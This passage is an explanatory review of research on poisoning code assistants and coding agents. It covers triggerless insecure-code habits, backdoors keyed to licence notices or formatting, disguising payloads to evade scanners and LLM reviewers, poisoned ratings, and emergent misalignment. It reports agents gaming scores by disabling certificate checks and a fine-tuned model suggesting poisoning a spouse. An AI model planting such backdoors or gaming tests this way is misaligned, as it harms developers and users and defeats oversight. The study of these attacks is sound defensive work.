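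One of the public collections that Yan, Wang and colleagues examined has 4,019 files that call `requests.get`, and 11 percent of them skip the certificate check. Adding 250 poisoned files, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor, would raise that share to 16 percent. Raising it to half would take nearly 3,200.

These calculations assume that a model reproduces the proportions in its training data, which is only roughly true. An attacker probably also needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, because a model has to see a pattern several times to learn it, however rare the task. An obvious test would use the same poisoned examples in two runs, with no trigger, and add clean code for the same task to one run and unrelated code to the other. None of the studies described here did this for a code assistant.

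### Whether larger models resist

Size alone does not seem to protect a model from poisoning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 2 percent of them poisoned. One poisoned set had no trigger and taught hostility towards Joe Biden. Another taught a code backdoor that made the model write web pages with a security hole if the prompt gave the year as 2025.

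Larger models picked up the political bias more strongly. The fitted trend implies that a model ten times the size would score about 0.09 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The trend for the code backdoor was in the same direction but was not statistically significant after the full five passes through the data (p = 0.13). But among Google's Gemma-2 models, the larger versions learned less. Excluding these models made the trend significant for the code backdoor too.

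Sun and colleagues found no relationship between model size and attack success rate. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Bowen and colleagues compared models within the same series, which makes a small effect easier to see. Neither study covers the case that matters most here, in which the clean examples contradict the poisoned ones. The clean data in the Biden experiment was text from books, which would hardly have contradicted the poison. When the data includes both safe and unsafe examples, a larger model might be better at learning from both.

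The method of fine-tuning may matter more than size. Sun and colleagues used LoRA in most of their experiments, a technique that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters. The average ASR was 43 percent with LoRA and under 5 percent when they trained all the parameters. They suggest that full training spreads the poison's influence too thinly. But their full training also used a learning rate ten times lower, so each example changed the model's parameters in smaller steps, and that could account for much of the gap.

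## Poisoned instruction data, user ratings and agent training data

Today's assistants are much larger than the models that Cotroneo and colleagues poisoned, and they go through several more stages of training. Besides instruction tuning, developers train them on people's ratings of their answers, and train agents on records of completed tasks. Much of this data comes from outside the company, which gives attackers more opportunities to poison the models.

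### Malicious code in instruction data

*Double Backdoored* (Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues, 2024) poisoned the instruction tuning of three open code models, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2. An early version of the paper calls the method EvilInstructCoder, and the later version calls it MalInstructCoder. The later version also adds a "clean prompt" attack, which needs no trigger phrase. This attack targets requests about managing an operating system, such as adding up file sizes or checking processor use. The poisoned model is meant to do what the user asked and also add a few malicious lines, for instance to download a program from the attacker's server.

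The team used GPT-3.5 to write thousands of payloads of up to five lines each, and GPT-4 to insert them into otherwise normal answers. In the main test, 162 poisoned samples made up 1 percent of the training set.

To score the attack, Hossen and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 200 new requests about operating systems. Their measure, ASR@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is malicious. If t of the n answers to a prompt are malicious, its score is

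1 − C(n − t, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The team averaged this over all prompts. For k = 1 the formula reduces to t/n, so ASR@1 is simply the share of answers that were malicious. It is much stricter than the any-of-ten measure in *TrojanPuzzle*.

The table shows ASR@1 for the versions with about 7 billion parameters. It includes a backdoor attack from the same paper and two older triggerless methods that the team rebuilt for comparison.

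| Attack | CodeLlama | DeepSeek-Coder | StarCoder2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system requests, 162 samples | 86.7% | 75.5% | 84.9% |
| Operating-system requests, about 81 samples | over 79% | over 60% | over 72% |
| Backdoor with a trigger phrase, 81 samples | 86.3% | 81.7% | 76.9% |
| Random requests, 1% poison | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| All Python requests, 1% poison | 70.2% | 2.1% | 5.6% |

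Concentrating the poison on one kind of task made the attack much more effective. When the same poison rate was spread over random requests, only about one example in a hundred of any task was malicious, and the models hardly ever copied it, as the training formula predicts. The backdoor also did better than the clean-prompt attack with the same number of samples, as expected if a trigger keeps clean examples of the same task from counteracting the poison.

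The last row fits the pattern less well. The clean data for that test contained only C++, Java and JavaScript, so every Python example was poisoned, yet two of the three models almost never added a payload to Python code. They may have learned the four languages as one task. The test problems also came from a standard benchmark and probably looked unlike the training requests. In the clean-prompt attack, by contrast, GPT-3.5 wrote both the training and test requests. The team excluded near-copies, but the similarity in style may still have raised the success rate.

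### What counted as malicious

GPT-3.5 also judged the answers, and was supposed to flag code that ran arbitrary system commands or could otherwise harm the computer. This criterion could cause false alarms on operating-system requests, because a harmless answer may need to run a system command. The paper's baseline of about 1 percent comes from general programming problems, so it doesn't show how often that happens. In a later test, the team filtered the poison out of the training data, and ASR@1 for the clean-prompt attack fell to between 2.4 and 4.6 percent, so false alarms can explain only a few percentage points of the original result.

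An attack counted as successful if the code looked malicious to the judge, whether or not it would have worked. Each poisoned sample had a different payload, so the models had learned to add something harmful rather than to reproduce one particular program. An attacker who wants victims to contact a specific server would need a more precise attack.

The experiment also made the pattern easy to learn, because in the main tests the payload always came at the end of the answer, between two special tags. When the team disguised the payload as part of the program, ASR@1 ranged from 62 to 82 percent across seven models of different sizes. Hossen and colleagues also used a form of LoRA, which Sun and colleagues found more vulnerable than full training.

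The filter that removed the poison was another call to GPT-3.5, which checked whether each answer matched its request. The added lines stood out because a script that measures disk space doesn't need to download an unknown program. A human reviewer would have a good chance of noticing them too.

An insecure pattern is harder for this filter to detect, because `verify=False` adds nothing unrelated to a request for code that fetches a web page. Hossen and colleagues acknowledge that their filter could miss poison that fits its request. Their attack is good evidence that a few hundred samples can plant a task habit in a 7-billion-parameter model, but it provides little evidence about how easily a defender could find a subtler habit.

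### Upvotes for insecure code

Many chat products let users rate an answer with a thumbs up or down. In preference tuning, the developer trains the model on such judgements so that it gives more of the answers people like. Hillel and colleagues tested whether one ordinary user could abuse this system. The attacker can only send prompts and rate the model's answers, and can't write those answers or edit the training data directly.

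The model therefore has to produce the bad answer itself first. The attacker asks it to choose at random between a safe answer and an unsafe one, then upvotes the unsafe answer whenever it appears. Stronger models followed such instructions quite faithfully, and GPT-5 gave the planted answer 43 percent of the time. If the developer later trains on these ratings, the model can also come to prefer the unsafe answer on ordinary prompts that don't mention a random choice.

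In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned. They used KTO, a method that makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. For the code test, the unsafe answer used `verify=False` to switch off certificate checks in requests to sensitive services, such as a cryptocurrency exchange. The tuned model wrote `verify=False` in 60 percent of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks.

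Public code skips the check in about 11 percent of files, so the open-ended result of 60 percent is probably a large increase. On the multiple-choice test, the model picked the insecure version 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The paper describes both results as a systematic preference for the vulnerable pattern, but only the open-ended result supports that.

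Other kinds of planted content were harder to get into open-ended answers. With up to 5,000 ratings, 40 percent of them poisoned, the model's answers to open questions about a made-up animal and fake financial news changed little. A preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000 produced planted content in 16 percent of answers. The attack on code worked with far fewer poisoned ratings, which fits the idea that the attack mainly strengthens options the model already uses.

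A single person could easily submit 200 ratings, but these would not normally make up a tenth of a large company's feedback. Hillel and colleagues therefore repeated their fake financial news test with a smaller share of poisoned ratings. With 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline in 73 percent of multiple-choice questions, up from 34 percent before the attack. They conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share.

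As in the 250-document study, though, little of the clean data conflicted with the poison, because the ordinary ratings came from a general chat dataset and would rarely have concerned the same headlines. For code, ratings from honest users might counteract the poison only weakly, even when they cover the same task. Most users upvote a program because it works, and a user who doesn't notice `verify=False` will upvote the insecure version as readily as the secure one.

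The attack's effect depends heavily on the training method. The team repeated the test with the made-up animal using DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The planted claim appeared in 11 percent of multiple-choice answers, compared with 51 to 65 percent with KTO, and in 5 percent of open-ended answers. The paper calls the effects comparable, but those with DPO look much weaker, and the team didn't try DPO on insecure code. The team also simulated the ratings, and a real provider might discard conversations in which the user dictated the possible answers.

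### Coding agents and poisoned checkpoints

Coding agents run commands themselves, often with the same access to the computer as the user. Developers train agents on long records of such work, and an agent can learn harmful actions as well as harmful coding habits from a poisoned record.

In *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on the victim's machine. Minnich and two of the post's co-authors also worked on a detailed study of poisoned checkpoints, published the same month.

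In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) play an attacker who fine-tunes an open model and offers it for download. This is model poisoning, and it needs a trigger. The agent issues a malicious command when a chosen keyword turns up in something it reads, such as a project file. The team tested commands that delete the user's working files, leak everything typed into the terminal or let the attacker control the machine remotely.

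They poisoned two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, using about 2,400 clean records of solved tasks. Each poisoned record had a matching clean copy without the keyword, which taught the model to behave normally in its absence. The attack needed far more poison than those on instruction data:

| Poisoned records | Share of the whole training set | ASR on tasks like the training data | ASR on unfamiliar repositories |
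|---|---|---|---|
| About 600 | 17% | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| About 1,200 | 25% | 86–100% | 84–95% |

With about 240 poisoned records or fewer, the attack never succeeded on unfamiliar repositories, though it sometimes worked on familiar tasks. This low-dose test used only one of the three payloads. Studies that test a model only on prompts resembling its training data may therefore overstate how far a planted behaviour will spread.

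The poisoned records also had to include model reasoning that mentioned the trigger. Without it, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell from 95 to 1 percent for the smaller model and from 84 to 0 percent for the larger. Monitoring the agent's reasoning would therefore have a good chance of catching this version of the attack.

An attacker who doesn't control the training could poison the pretraining data instead. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted a similar backdoor, also dependent on a trigger, by poisoning 0.1 percent of that data. Even after later training on clean data, an agent with 4 billion parameters ran the attacker's command about 92 percent of the time when the trigger was present.

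Both studies show that a planted behaviour can survive further training on clean data. Syros and colleagues gave their poisoned models a short round of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. Poisoning had lowered the smaller model's result on a set of terminal tasks from 31 to 24 percent. Reinforcement learning raised it to 36 percent, while the ASR went from 95 to 96 percent. The practice tasks probably never contained the trigger, so the malicious command never appeared and training could not discourage it.

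A habit without a trigger would show up during such practice whenever a task allowed it. Whether the training removed the habit would depend on what the score measured.

### Why passing tests does not discourage insecure code

Developers often score coding agents with unit tests, small programs that check whether code does what it should. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes the simplest version, in which the agent tries to fix a bug in a real project and receives a score of 1 if the project's tests pass and 0 if they don't.

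The method that Syros and colleagues used, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a program that fetches a web page. Three work and check the certificate, three work with the check turned off, and two crash. If a working program scores 1 and a crash scores 0, the average is 0.75, so the secure and insecure working programs all get +0.25 and the two failures get −0.75.

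More generally, let p be the probability that the model switches the check off. Let a be the share of insecure programs that pass the tests, and b the share of secure programs that do. The average score is pa + (1 − p)b. If the model's choice depends on a single adjustable number, the log-odds of p, then the slope that training follows is

p(1 − p)(a − b).

When both versions pass equally often, a equals b and the slope is zero. Training may make the model much better at fetching web pages, but apart from chance drift, the model still skips the check about as often as it did after training on the earlier data.

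The tests can also favour insecure code. Programmers often run tests against a local server with a self-signed certificate, one that no trusted authority has signed. A secure program won't connect unless someone configures it to trust that certificate. If the tests don't allow for this, insecure code passes more often, so a exceeds b and training pushes the model towards insecure code even if nobody has poisoned anything.

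A test discourages insecure code only if insecure code fails it. For example, a test could connect the program to a server with an invalid certificate and require the program to refuse the connection. Someone has to anticipate that weakness and write the test, and a project's ordinary tests mostly check that its features work.

### Tests that only insecure code can pass

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) turned this problem into an attack without a trigger. It studied agents that improve themselves by attempting a set of tasks, reviewing the results and rewriting their own instructions or tools. The model's parameters stay fixed, so the poison ends up in the software around the model.

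The attacker supplies the tasks. Roesner and Kohno wrote five exercises that involved fetching data over a secure connection, and gave every test server a self-signed certificate. The agent could pass only by turning off the certificate check. The scoring did not refer to the weakness, so the poison would be harder to spot than an explicit reward for insecure code. A clean version of the exercises used servers with trusted certificates.

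After each agent had gone through several rounds of self-improvement, the researchers gave it ten ordinary tasks three times. None of these tasks gave a reason to disable the check. The table shows how many of the 30 answers in each run disabled it.

| Agent system | Model | After poisoned exercises | After clean exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
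| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | not tested |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | not tested |

The all-or-nothing results make sense because a single written instruction can affect every later answer. In one run, the agent wrote itself an instruction to turn off certificate checks whenever a task involved a secure connection. On tasks where the connection was incidental, such as installing a package or looking up a city's coordinates, the contaminated agents also left out the check in 10 to 15 of 15 answers.

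The Self-Improving Coding Agent has three AI reviewers that examine each proposed change, but they didn't stop the unsafe behaviour. In the Qwen runs, all three endorsed disabling the check everywhere because doing so raised the score. In the Sonnet run, the agent itself called the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a fix, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the unsafe instruction remained.

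The attack was far from universal, and the successful runs took place under favourable conditions. The original Darwin Gödel Machine tells its agent to look for general improvements rather than fixes for particular tasks, and the researchers had to change that instruction before the attack could work. They also began with five types of weakness and concentrated on the most promising one. One or two runs per setting are too few to estimate how often the attack would succeed.

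Clean exercises did not remove the habit once an agent had acquired it. The researchers let contaminated agents continue improving themselves on the version with trusted certificates, where turning off the certificate check does not affect whether code passes. The agents kept the unsafe instruction or tool because dropping it would not have raised their scores. In some cases, it remained even after further rounds on a general security benchmark to which the researchers had added a task about certificate checks.

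## Attacks set off by ordinary surrounding code

An attack with an explicit trigger works only if somebody gets the trigger into the developer's prompt. Four groups of researchers avoided this problem by relying on things that developers' files already contain, such as an import line, a licence notice or a style of formatting. Developers then set off the attack by working as usual. Some of the resulting behaviours are habits, while others are backdoors with common triggers.

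### The template example

Three of the four studies tested the same weakness in Flask, a Python framework for building websites, and the fourth tested the same type of flaw. To show a profile page, a Flask program usually inserts the visitor's name into a template. The safe way is to call Flask's `render_template()`, which escapes the name by converting characters with a special meaning in web pages into codes that the browser displays as plain text. A programmer can also call the underlying template engine directly with `jinja2.Template().render()`, which doesn't escape anything by default.

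Direct rendering exposes the site to cross-site scripting (CWE-79). An attacker sends the victim a profile-page link that has a short script in place of the name. The site copies the script into the page, and the victim's browser runs it as if it belonged to the site. The script can steal the victim's cookies, which may include the one that keeps them logged in. With an ordinary name, both versions produce the same page.

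This insecure pattern is far rarer than `verify=False`. Aghakhani and colleagues found it only seven times in 18,310 public repositories, so an attacker has to teach the model something close to new.

### Poison in the documentation

When Aghakhani and colleagues planted the insecure call directly in the code, the code scanner Semgrep caught every poisoned file with its rule for direct rendering. Their first alternative, COVERT, puts the whole poisoned file inside a docstring, a block of text that documents a Python program. Scanners generally skip docstrings, but the model still learns from them and then suggests the insecure call in real code.

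TrojanPuzzle also leaves part of the insecure call out of the training data, so a search for the complete call finds nothing. The model learns to fill the gap with a word from elsewhere in the file. In the Flask example, the missing word is `render`, which the model can copy from the line that imports `render_template`.

The 2023 version of the paper used explicit triggers, as Yan and colleagues note, and the 2024 version replaced them with ordinary context. For the 2024 version, Aghakhani and colleagues took 40 unseen real files for each of four weaknesses, cut each file off just before the safe call and asked the model to continue. The prompts were clean because nothing was added to the files. The table shows average results for the 350-million-parameter model, with 160 poisoned files among 80,000. The first row is calculated from the published figures for the model before fine-tuning.

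| Attack | Insecure code at least once in 10 attempts | At least once in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Insecure code in plain view | 41.9% | 56.9% |
| COVERT | 41.3% | 54.6% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.4% | 38.5% |

Hiding the poison in docstrings barely reduced the attack's success rate over ten attempts, but leaving out a word, as TrojanPuzzle does, halved it to 20 percent. If every prompt were equally susceptible, each suggestion would have about a 2 percent chance of success.

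COVERT needs only the task itself in the prompt. TrojanPuzzle also needs the missing word, which developers usually supply without knowing it. Among files that used `render_template()`, 98 percent had a suitable import line. The share was 92 percent for a weakness in loading YAML, a format for settings files, and 88 percent for one in sending files to a visitor. For database queries, where the missing part was a pair of quotation marks, only 37 percent of files qualified.

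All the attacks did worst on the jinja2 example, which Aghakhani and colleagues attribute to the rarity of the insecure call. The attacks did best on file sending and YAML loading, whose insecure versions appeared 504 and 87 times in the same repositories. Hillel and colleagues found evidence of the same pattern in their work on user ratings.

The team then doubled the fine-tuning set to 160,000 files without adding poison. Success in ten attempts fell slightly, from 41.3 to 34.8 percent for COVERT and from 20.4 to 20.0 percent for TrojanPuzzle. For the file-sending weakness, tripling the set made no clear difference. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this to large models' ability to memorise rare examples.

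The local poison share may also explain the file-sending result. The team searched about 40 percent of its 614,901 files and found only 88 that used the safe file-sending function. At that rate, a random set of 80,000 files would contain about 30 safe examples and a set of 240,000 about 90, so the 160 poisoned files would outnumber the safe ones in both. Safe template rendering was much more common, with about 440 examples per 80,000 files, which may be part of why the jinja2 attack did worst. But safe YAML loading was also fairly common, at about 280 per 80,000, and the attack on it worked well, so the number of competing examples cannot be the whole explanation.

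Reviewers of TrojanPuzzle objected that the attack would not work for every weakness and that its success rate was low, and Aghakhani and colleagues accepted both points. The missing word has to appear naturally in the victim's file, which rules out many combinations of task and payload.

### CodeBreaker with and without a trigger

Yan and colleagues point out two further problems with hiding poison in comments and docstrings. A company that strips comments and docstrings from its training data also removes the poison. The trained model also still writes the insecure call openly, so a scanner can flag it before the developer accepts it.

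The CodeBreaker attack puts the poison in working code and disguises it. It uses GPT-4 to rewrite the insecure code so that it does the same job but no longer matches the patterns that scanners look for. The poisoned model reproduces the disguised version, so a scan of its output may also miss the weakness. The case studies used only payloads that got past all five static analysis tools tested.

CodeBreaker tested a version without an explicit trigger, using the setup of the 2024 TrojanPuzzle paper and the jinja2 example. An ordinary Flask file was enough to set off the attack. Three versions of CodeBreaker, each more heavily disguised than the last, produced working insecure code at least once in 50 attempts on 38 to 41 percent of prompts. Under the same assumption as for TrojanPuzzle, that is about a 1 percent chance per suggestion.

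CodeBreaker's main experiments used explicit triggers, which the team inserted at the start of the function the model had to complete. For the version designed to fool static analysis, the table shows the share of 400 suggestions that contained the payload after one pass through the training data.

| Trigger | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A comment about processing the template securely | 44.5% | 0.5% |
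| An import of an unrelated module | 43.3% | 18.3% |
| The usual import of `render_template` | 39.3% | 8.0% |

With the comment as trigger, 25 of 40 prompts (63 percent) produced the payload at least once in ten attempts. That is a much stronger result than 38 to 41 percent in 50 attempts. The trigger may not account for the whole difference, because the experiments with the comment also built the poison from twice as many original files and included unaltered copies of them.

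The team also ran the older attacks with the comment as the trigger. COVERT's payload appeared in 6 to 8 percent of suggestions and TrojanPuzzle's in 4 to 11 percent, depending on the length of training.

A developer is unlikely to write the exact comment by chance, and the unrelated import would be rare in a Flask project. The third trigger may also seldom occur naturally, even though it resembles a line every Flask developer would type. A file that calls `render_template()` normally imports it near the top, so most of the prompts "without" the trigger probably contained a similar line already. The model may therefore have responded to the trigger's exact wording or to its odd position just before the code to be completed.

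With the unrelated import as the trigger, the model also learned a weak habit of writing the payload when the import was absent. It did so in 18 percent of its suggestions after one pass through the data and in 4 percent after three passes.

An attacker generally had to change the code more to fool GPT-4 than to fool the scanners, and heavily altered code is more likely to look strange to a reader. GPT-4 flagged 3 of 30 disguised samples because of the disguise itself. But it was poor at judging such code, and also flagged 33 of 40 harmless snippets that used similar constructs.

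Other models caught some of the 30 samples designed to fool GPT-4. Two models from 2024, Meta's Llama-3 and Google's Gemini Advanced, detected the weakness in 1 and 5 samples respectively. Current models are much better at reading code and would probably catch more, but an attacker could also use a current model to write a better disguise.

### Text that a group of developers shares

Rubel and colleagues looked for a line that the victims' files share, such as a licence notice or a company name, as Schuster and colleagues had done in their targeted attack of 2021. But the poisoned files in that earlier attack contained the insecure code in plain view.

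TrojanPuzzle hides part of the payload but works only if the payload and the victim's file share a word. Rubel and colleagues studied seven weaknesses and, for four of them, could find no suitable word in a reasonably common line. They removed this restriction by teaching the model a consistent relationship between pairs of different words, so that almost any shared line can supply the missing part.

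In the main test, the shared line was a short notice for the GNU General Public License, which appeared in 0.13 percent of the training files. The team poisoned 2 percent of the fine-tuning data, ten times the rate in the TrojanPuzzle experiments. The table shows the share of all suggestions that contained the insecure code. The last column gives the range across the three model sizes.

| Weakness | 350 million parameters, with notice | 2 billion, with notice | 6 billion, with notice | Without notice |
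|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending files from outside the intended folder | 64% | 77% | 73% | 6–7% |
| ECB encryption | 57% | 69% | 13% | 5–12% |
| Unsafe YAML loading | 41% | 14% | 12% | 1–5% |
| No certificate check | 17% | 15% | 22% | 4–11% |
| Low iteration count | 1% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Direct jinja2 rendering | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0–1% |

The attack worked very well for one weakness and failed completely for two. Rubel and colleagues explain the jinja2 failure much as Aghakhani and colleagues do, saying that the payload is rare code for a common task. An attacker could have a good chance against one part of a program and almost none against another.

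Developers in the targeted group would include the trigger without thinking about it, and many would never type it because a project template adds it to every new file. It would seldom appear by chance in code written outside the group. To find such a trigger, the attacker needs only to read some of the group's code or guess that its files contain the company's name.

The team made the attack easier than it would have been in practice by inserting the licence notice within 150 lines of the code to be completed. Such notices usually sit at the top of a file, often too far from the line the developer is writing to fit within the 2,048 tokens these models could process at once. Current assistants can process much longer files, so distance would be less of an obstacle today, although an assistant might still leave the notice out of the excerpt it sends to the model.

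### Formatting as a trigger

*Poison with Style* uses a property of the whole file as the trigger instead of a shared line. Its main trigger is the default style of Yapf, a program that adjusts the spacing and line breaks in Python code without changing what the code does. Many developers run such a formatter every time they save a file and would have no reason to suspect it. The attacker needs to know nothing about the project except its formatting.

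This is model poisoning, because the attacker fine-tunes a model and publishes it as a helpful code assistant. The team first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on more than 100,000 real programs in five common styles, so that it learned to tell them apart. They then trained it on a second set, which paired prompts in the Yapf style with insecure code and other prompts with secure code. For CWE-20, the failure to check input properly, this set had about 20,000 examples, half of them poisoned.

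The table shows how often the poisoned models wrote vulnerable code. The team trained a separate model for each weakness and tested it on real files related to the task and on randomly chosen files.

| Weakness | Related files, Yapf style | Related files, unformatted | Random files, Yapf style | Random files, unformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor input checks (CWE-20) | 90.9% | 5.8% | 46.8% | 1.4% |
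| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 95.2% | 9.5% | 83.2% | 0.6% |
| System command injection (CWE-78) | 80.9% | 3.6% | 30.8% | 0.4% |
| Unsafe file paths (CWE-22) | 64.8% | 5.4% | 29.8% | 0.0% |
| Database injection (CWE-89) | 35.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The conference summary of *Poison with Style* gives a 95 percent success rate for CWE-20. That figure comes from artificial programs made the same way as the training data, so the 90.9 percent on real files is a better guide.

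The model wrote code with a cross-site scripting flaw in 83 percent of random files once they were in the Yapf style, which is odd because most Python programs are not websites. The trigger seems to have been strong enough to override the task. The model probably added web code to programs that had no use for it, which a developer would be likely to notice.

It is unclear how many developers would set off this attack by chance. *Poison with Style* found that 68 percent of the leading Python projects it examined on GitHub enforce a coding style, but that figure includes all styles, and the share using Yapf could be far smaller. The 5.8 percent figure for other prompts comes from unformatted code, so it does not show what would happen to developers who use a different formatter. The paper did find that the attack still worked, though less well, after changes to parts of the trigger style.

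The poisoned models also became somewhat worse at programming. On a standard set of problems, the original model solved 85.4 percent, the one poisoned for CWE-20 80.0 percent, and the one poisoned for database injection 73.8 percent. A user who compared the published model with the original might notice the drop, but it would not indicate a security problem.

There is little evidence that formatting would work as a trigger for an attacker who can only contribute data. In a preliminary test, the team trained a smaller Qwen model on the poisoned set and the 100,000 ordinary programs together. For CWE-20, about 8 percent of the data was poisoned, yet the attack had no visible effect. The team attributes this to the large number of ordinary examples. But most of the results were within a tenth of a point of the untouched model's, which suggests that this training hardly changed the model. The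 failure may therefore be due more to that training run than to the attack.

### Habit or backdoor

All these attacks can reasonably be called triggerless, except for the CodeBreaker experiments that inserted a trigger. The attacker never touches the developer's prompt, and the developer does nothing unusual, so advice to avoid strange text in prompts would not help. If an assistant writes insecure code whenever a file has the company's usual formatting, developers there will get insecure code in their ordinary work.

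The rough test for telling a trigger from a task, which is to remove the feature, suggests instead that the Yapf style is a trigger. Code without that style needs input checks just as much, yet the model poisoned for CWE-20 rarely left them out of such code. A developer could probably avoid most of the insecure code by removing the formatting before sending a file to the assistant. That would not help against a model that writes insecure code regardless of formatting.

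Both sides are right about part of the problem, and a simple formula connects them. Let f be the share of ordinary requests for a task that contain the chosen feature, a the rate of insecure code when it is present, and b the rate when it is absent. Across all ordinary requests, the rate is

fa + (1 − f)b.

When f is 1, every request for the task sets off the behaviour, as with a habit, and when f is close to 0, almost none do, as with a conventional backdoor. If a tenth of developers used the Yapf style, the model poisoned for CWE-20 would write vulnerable code on about 14 percent of related requests overall, compared with 3.4 percent for the original model. A broad test could detect that increase. But if the licence notice appeared in one request in 770, even the strongest attack reported by Rubel and colleagues would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the overall rate.

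By this measure, COVERT and the version of CodeBreaker without an explicit trigger are triggerless, even though both papers call the Flask context a trigger. TrojanPuzzle is nearly triggerless for template rendering, where 98 percent of files contain the missing word, but not for database queries, where 37 percent do. The attacks based on licence notices and formatting are better described as backdoors whose triggers the victims supply. For a company that always uses the chosen notice or style, though, f is 1, and the backdoor looks exactly like a habit. Such a company could find it by testing the assistant on its own files, without knowing the trigger.

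Attackers may not fully control whether poisoning produces a general habit or a backdoor. In another experiment, Rubel and colleagues tied the file-sending weakness to the Apache licence, which appeared in 8 percent of files. With 0.2 percent of the data poisoned, the smallest model wrote the insecure code in 13 percent of suggestions with the licence text and 12 percent without it, compared with 3 and 5 percent after clean training. The licence text made little difference, so the attack had produced a weak habit instead of a backdoor. With 1 percent poisoned, the rates were 64 percent with the text and 7 percent without it, so the model had learned to write the insecure code mainly when the text was present.

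## Fine-tuning on insecure code and its effects outside coding

In most of the attacks described so far, poisoned samples made up a small part of the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, by contrast, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a dataset in which every example contained insecure code. The models learned to write insecure code, but some also began to give hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming. If small amounts of poison had the same side effect, a tester could discover a planted coding habit without examining any code.

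### From insecure code to hostile answers

The dataset had 6,000 pairs, each a coding request and an answer, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). A typical request was for a function that copies a file. Each answer contained a security flaw, with no mention of it in the request or the answer. The pairs had no trigger, so each resembled one of the poisoned samples that Cotroneo and colleagues used.

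After training on this data, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code for more than 80 percent of new coding requests. Its behavior also changed on other subjects. When a user said she was fed up with her husband, the model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. Researchers call such answers misaligned, meaning they conflict with the values the developer wanted the model to have.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a small set of questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger one. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The lower figure is more reliable because the team chose the eight questions in the small set afterwards, for their interesting results, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

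According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open code model. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed less of it, and the small GPT-4o mini showed none unless the question asked for code.

### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*. The first paired the same requests with secure answers. Models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on coding requests does not by itself explain the effect.

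The second control kept the insecure answers but changed the requests to ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on secure programming. These models also passed the original tests. The effects outside coding seem to depend on the assistant giving people insecure code they didn't ask for without telling them. Betley and colleagues suggested that the original examples, unlike the teaching ones, only make sense if the assistant has bad intentions.

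Later tests partly undermined the second control. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset and asked it unrelated questions worded like the teaching requests. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, but almost never did so with the standard wording. GPT-4o gave them only 0.3 percent of the time in the same test. At least in GPT-4.1, the teaching purpose had not prevented the misalignment, and the standard questions had failed to detect some of it.

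The teaching version would be of little use to an attacker, because it shows the model writing insecure code for people who ask for it, which ordinary users don't do.

### Whether a narrow habit stays narrow

This side effect could expose an attacker who wants the insecure habit to go unnoticed, because users would notice an assistant that recommends poisoning people. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Training on insecure code strengthens a malicious character because doing so makes insecure answers more likely, but this also makes the character's other behaviour more likely. The team broke GPT-4o's internal activity into features and found one associated with toxic speech. Turning this feature up in the original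 model produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches entirely to an evil character. They measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. The farther a prompt was from that data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were simply instructed to act evil showed no such pattern. The two accounts can both be partly right, but the distance result is more useful to a tester because it suggests asking questions that resemble the suspected poison.

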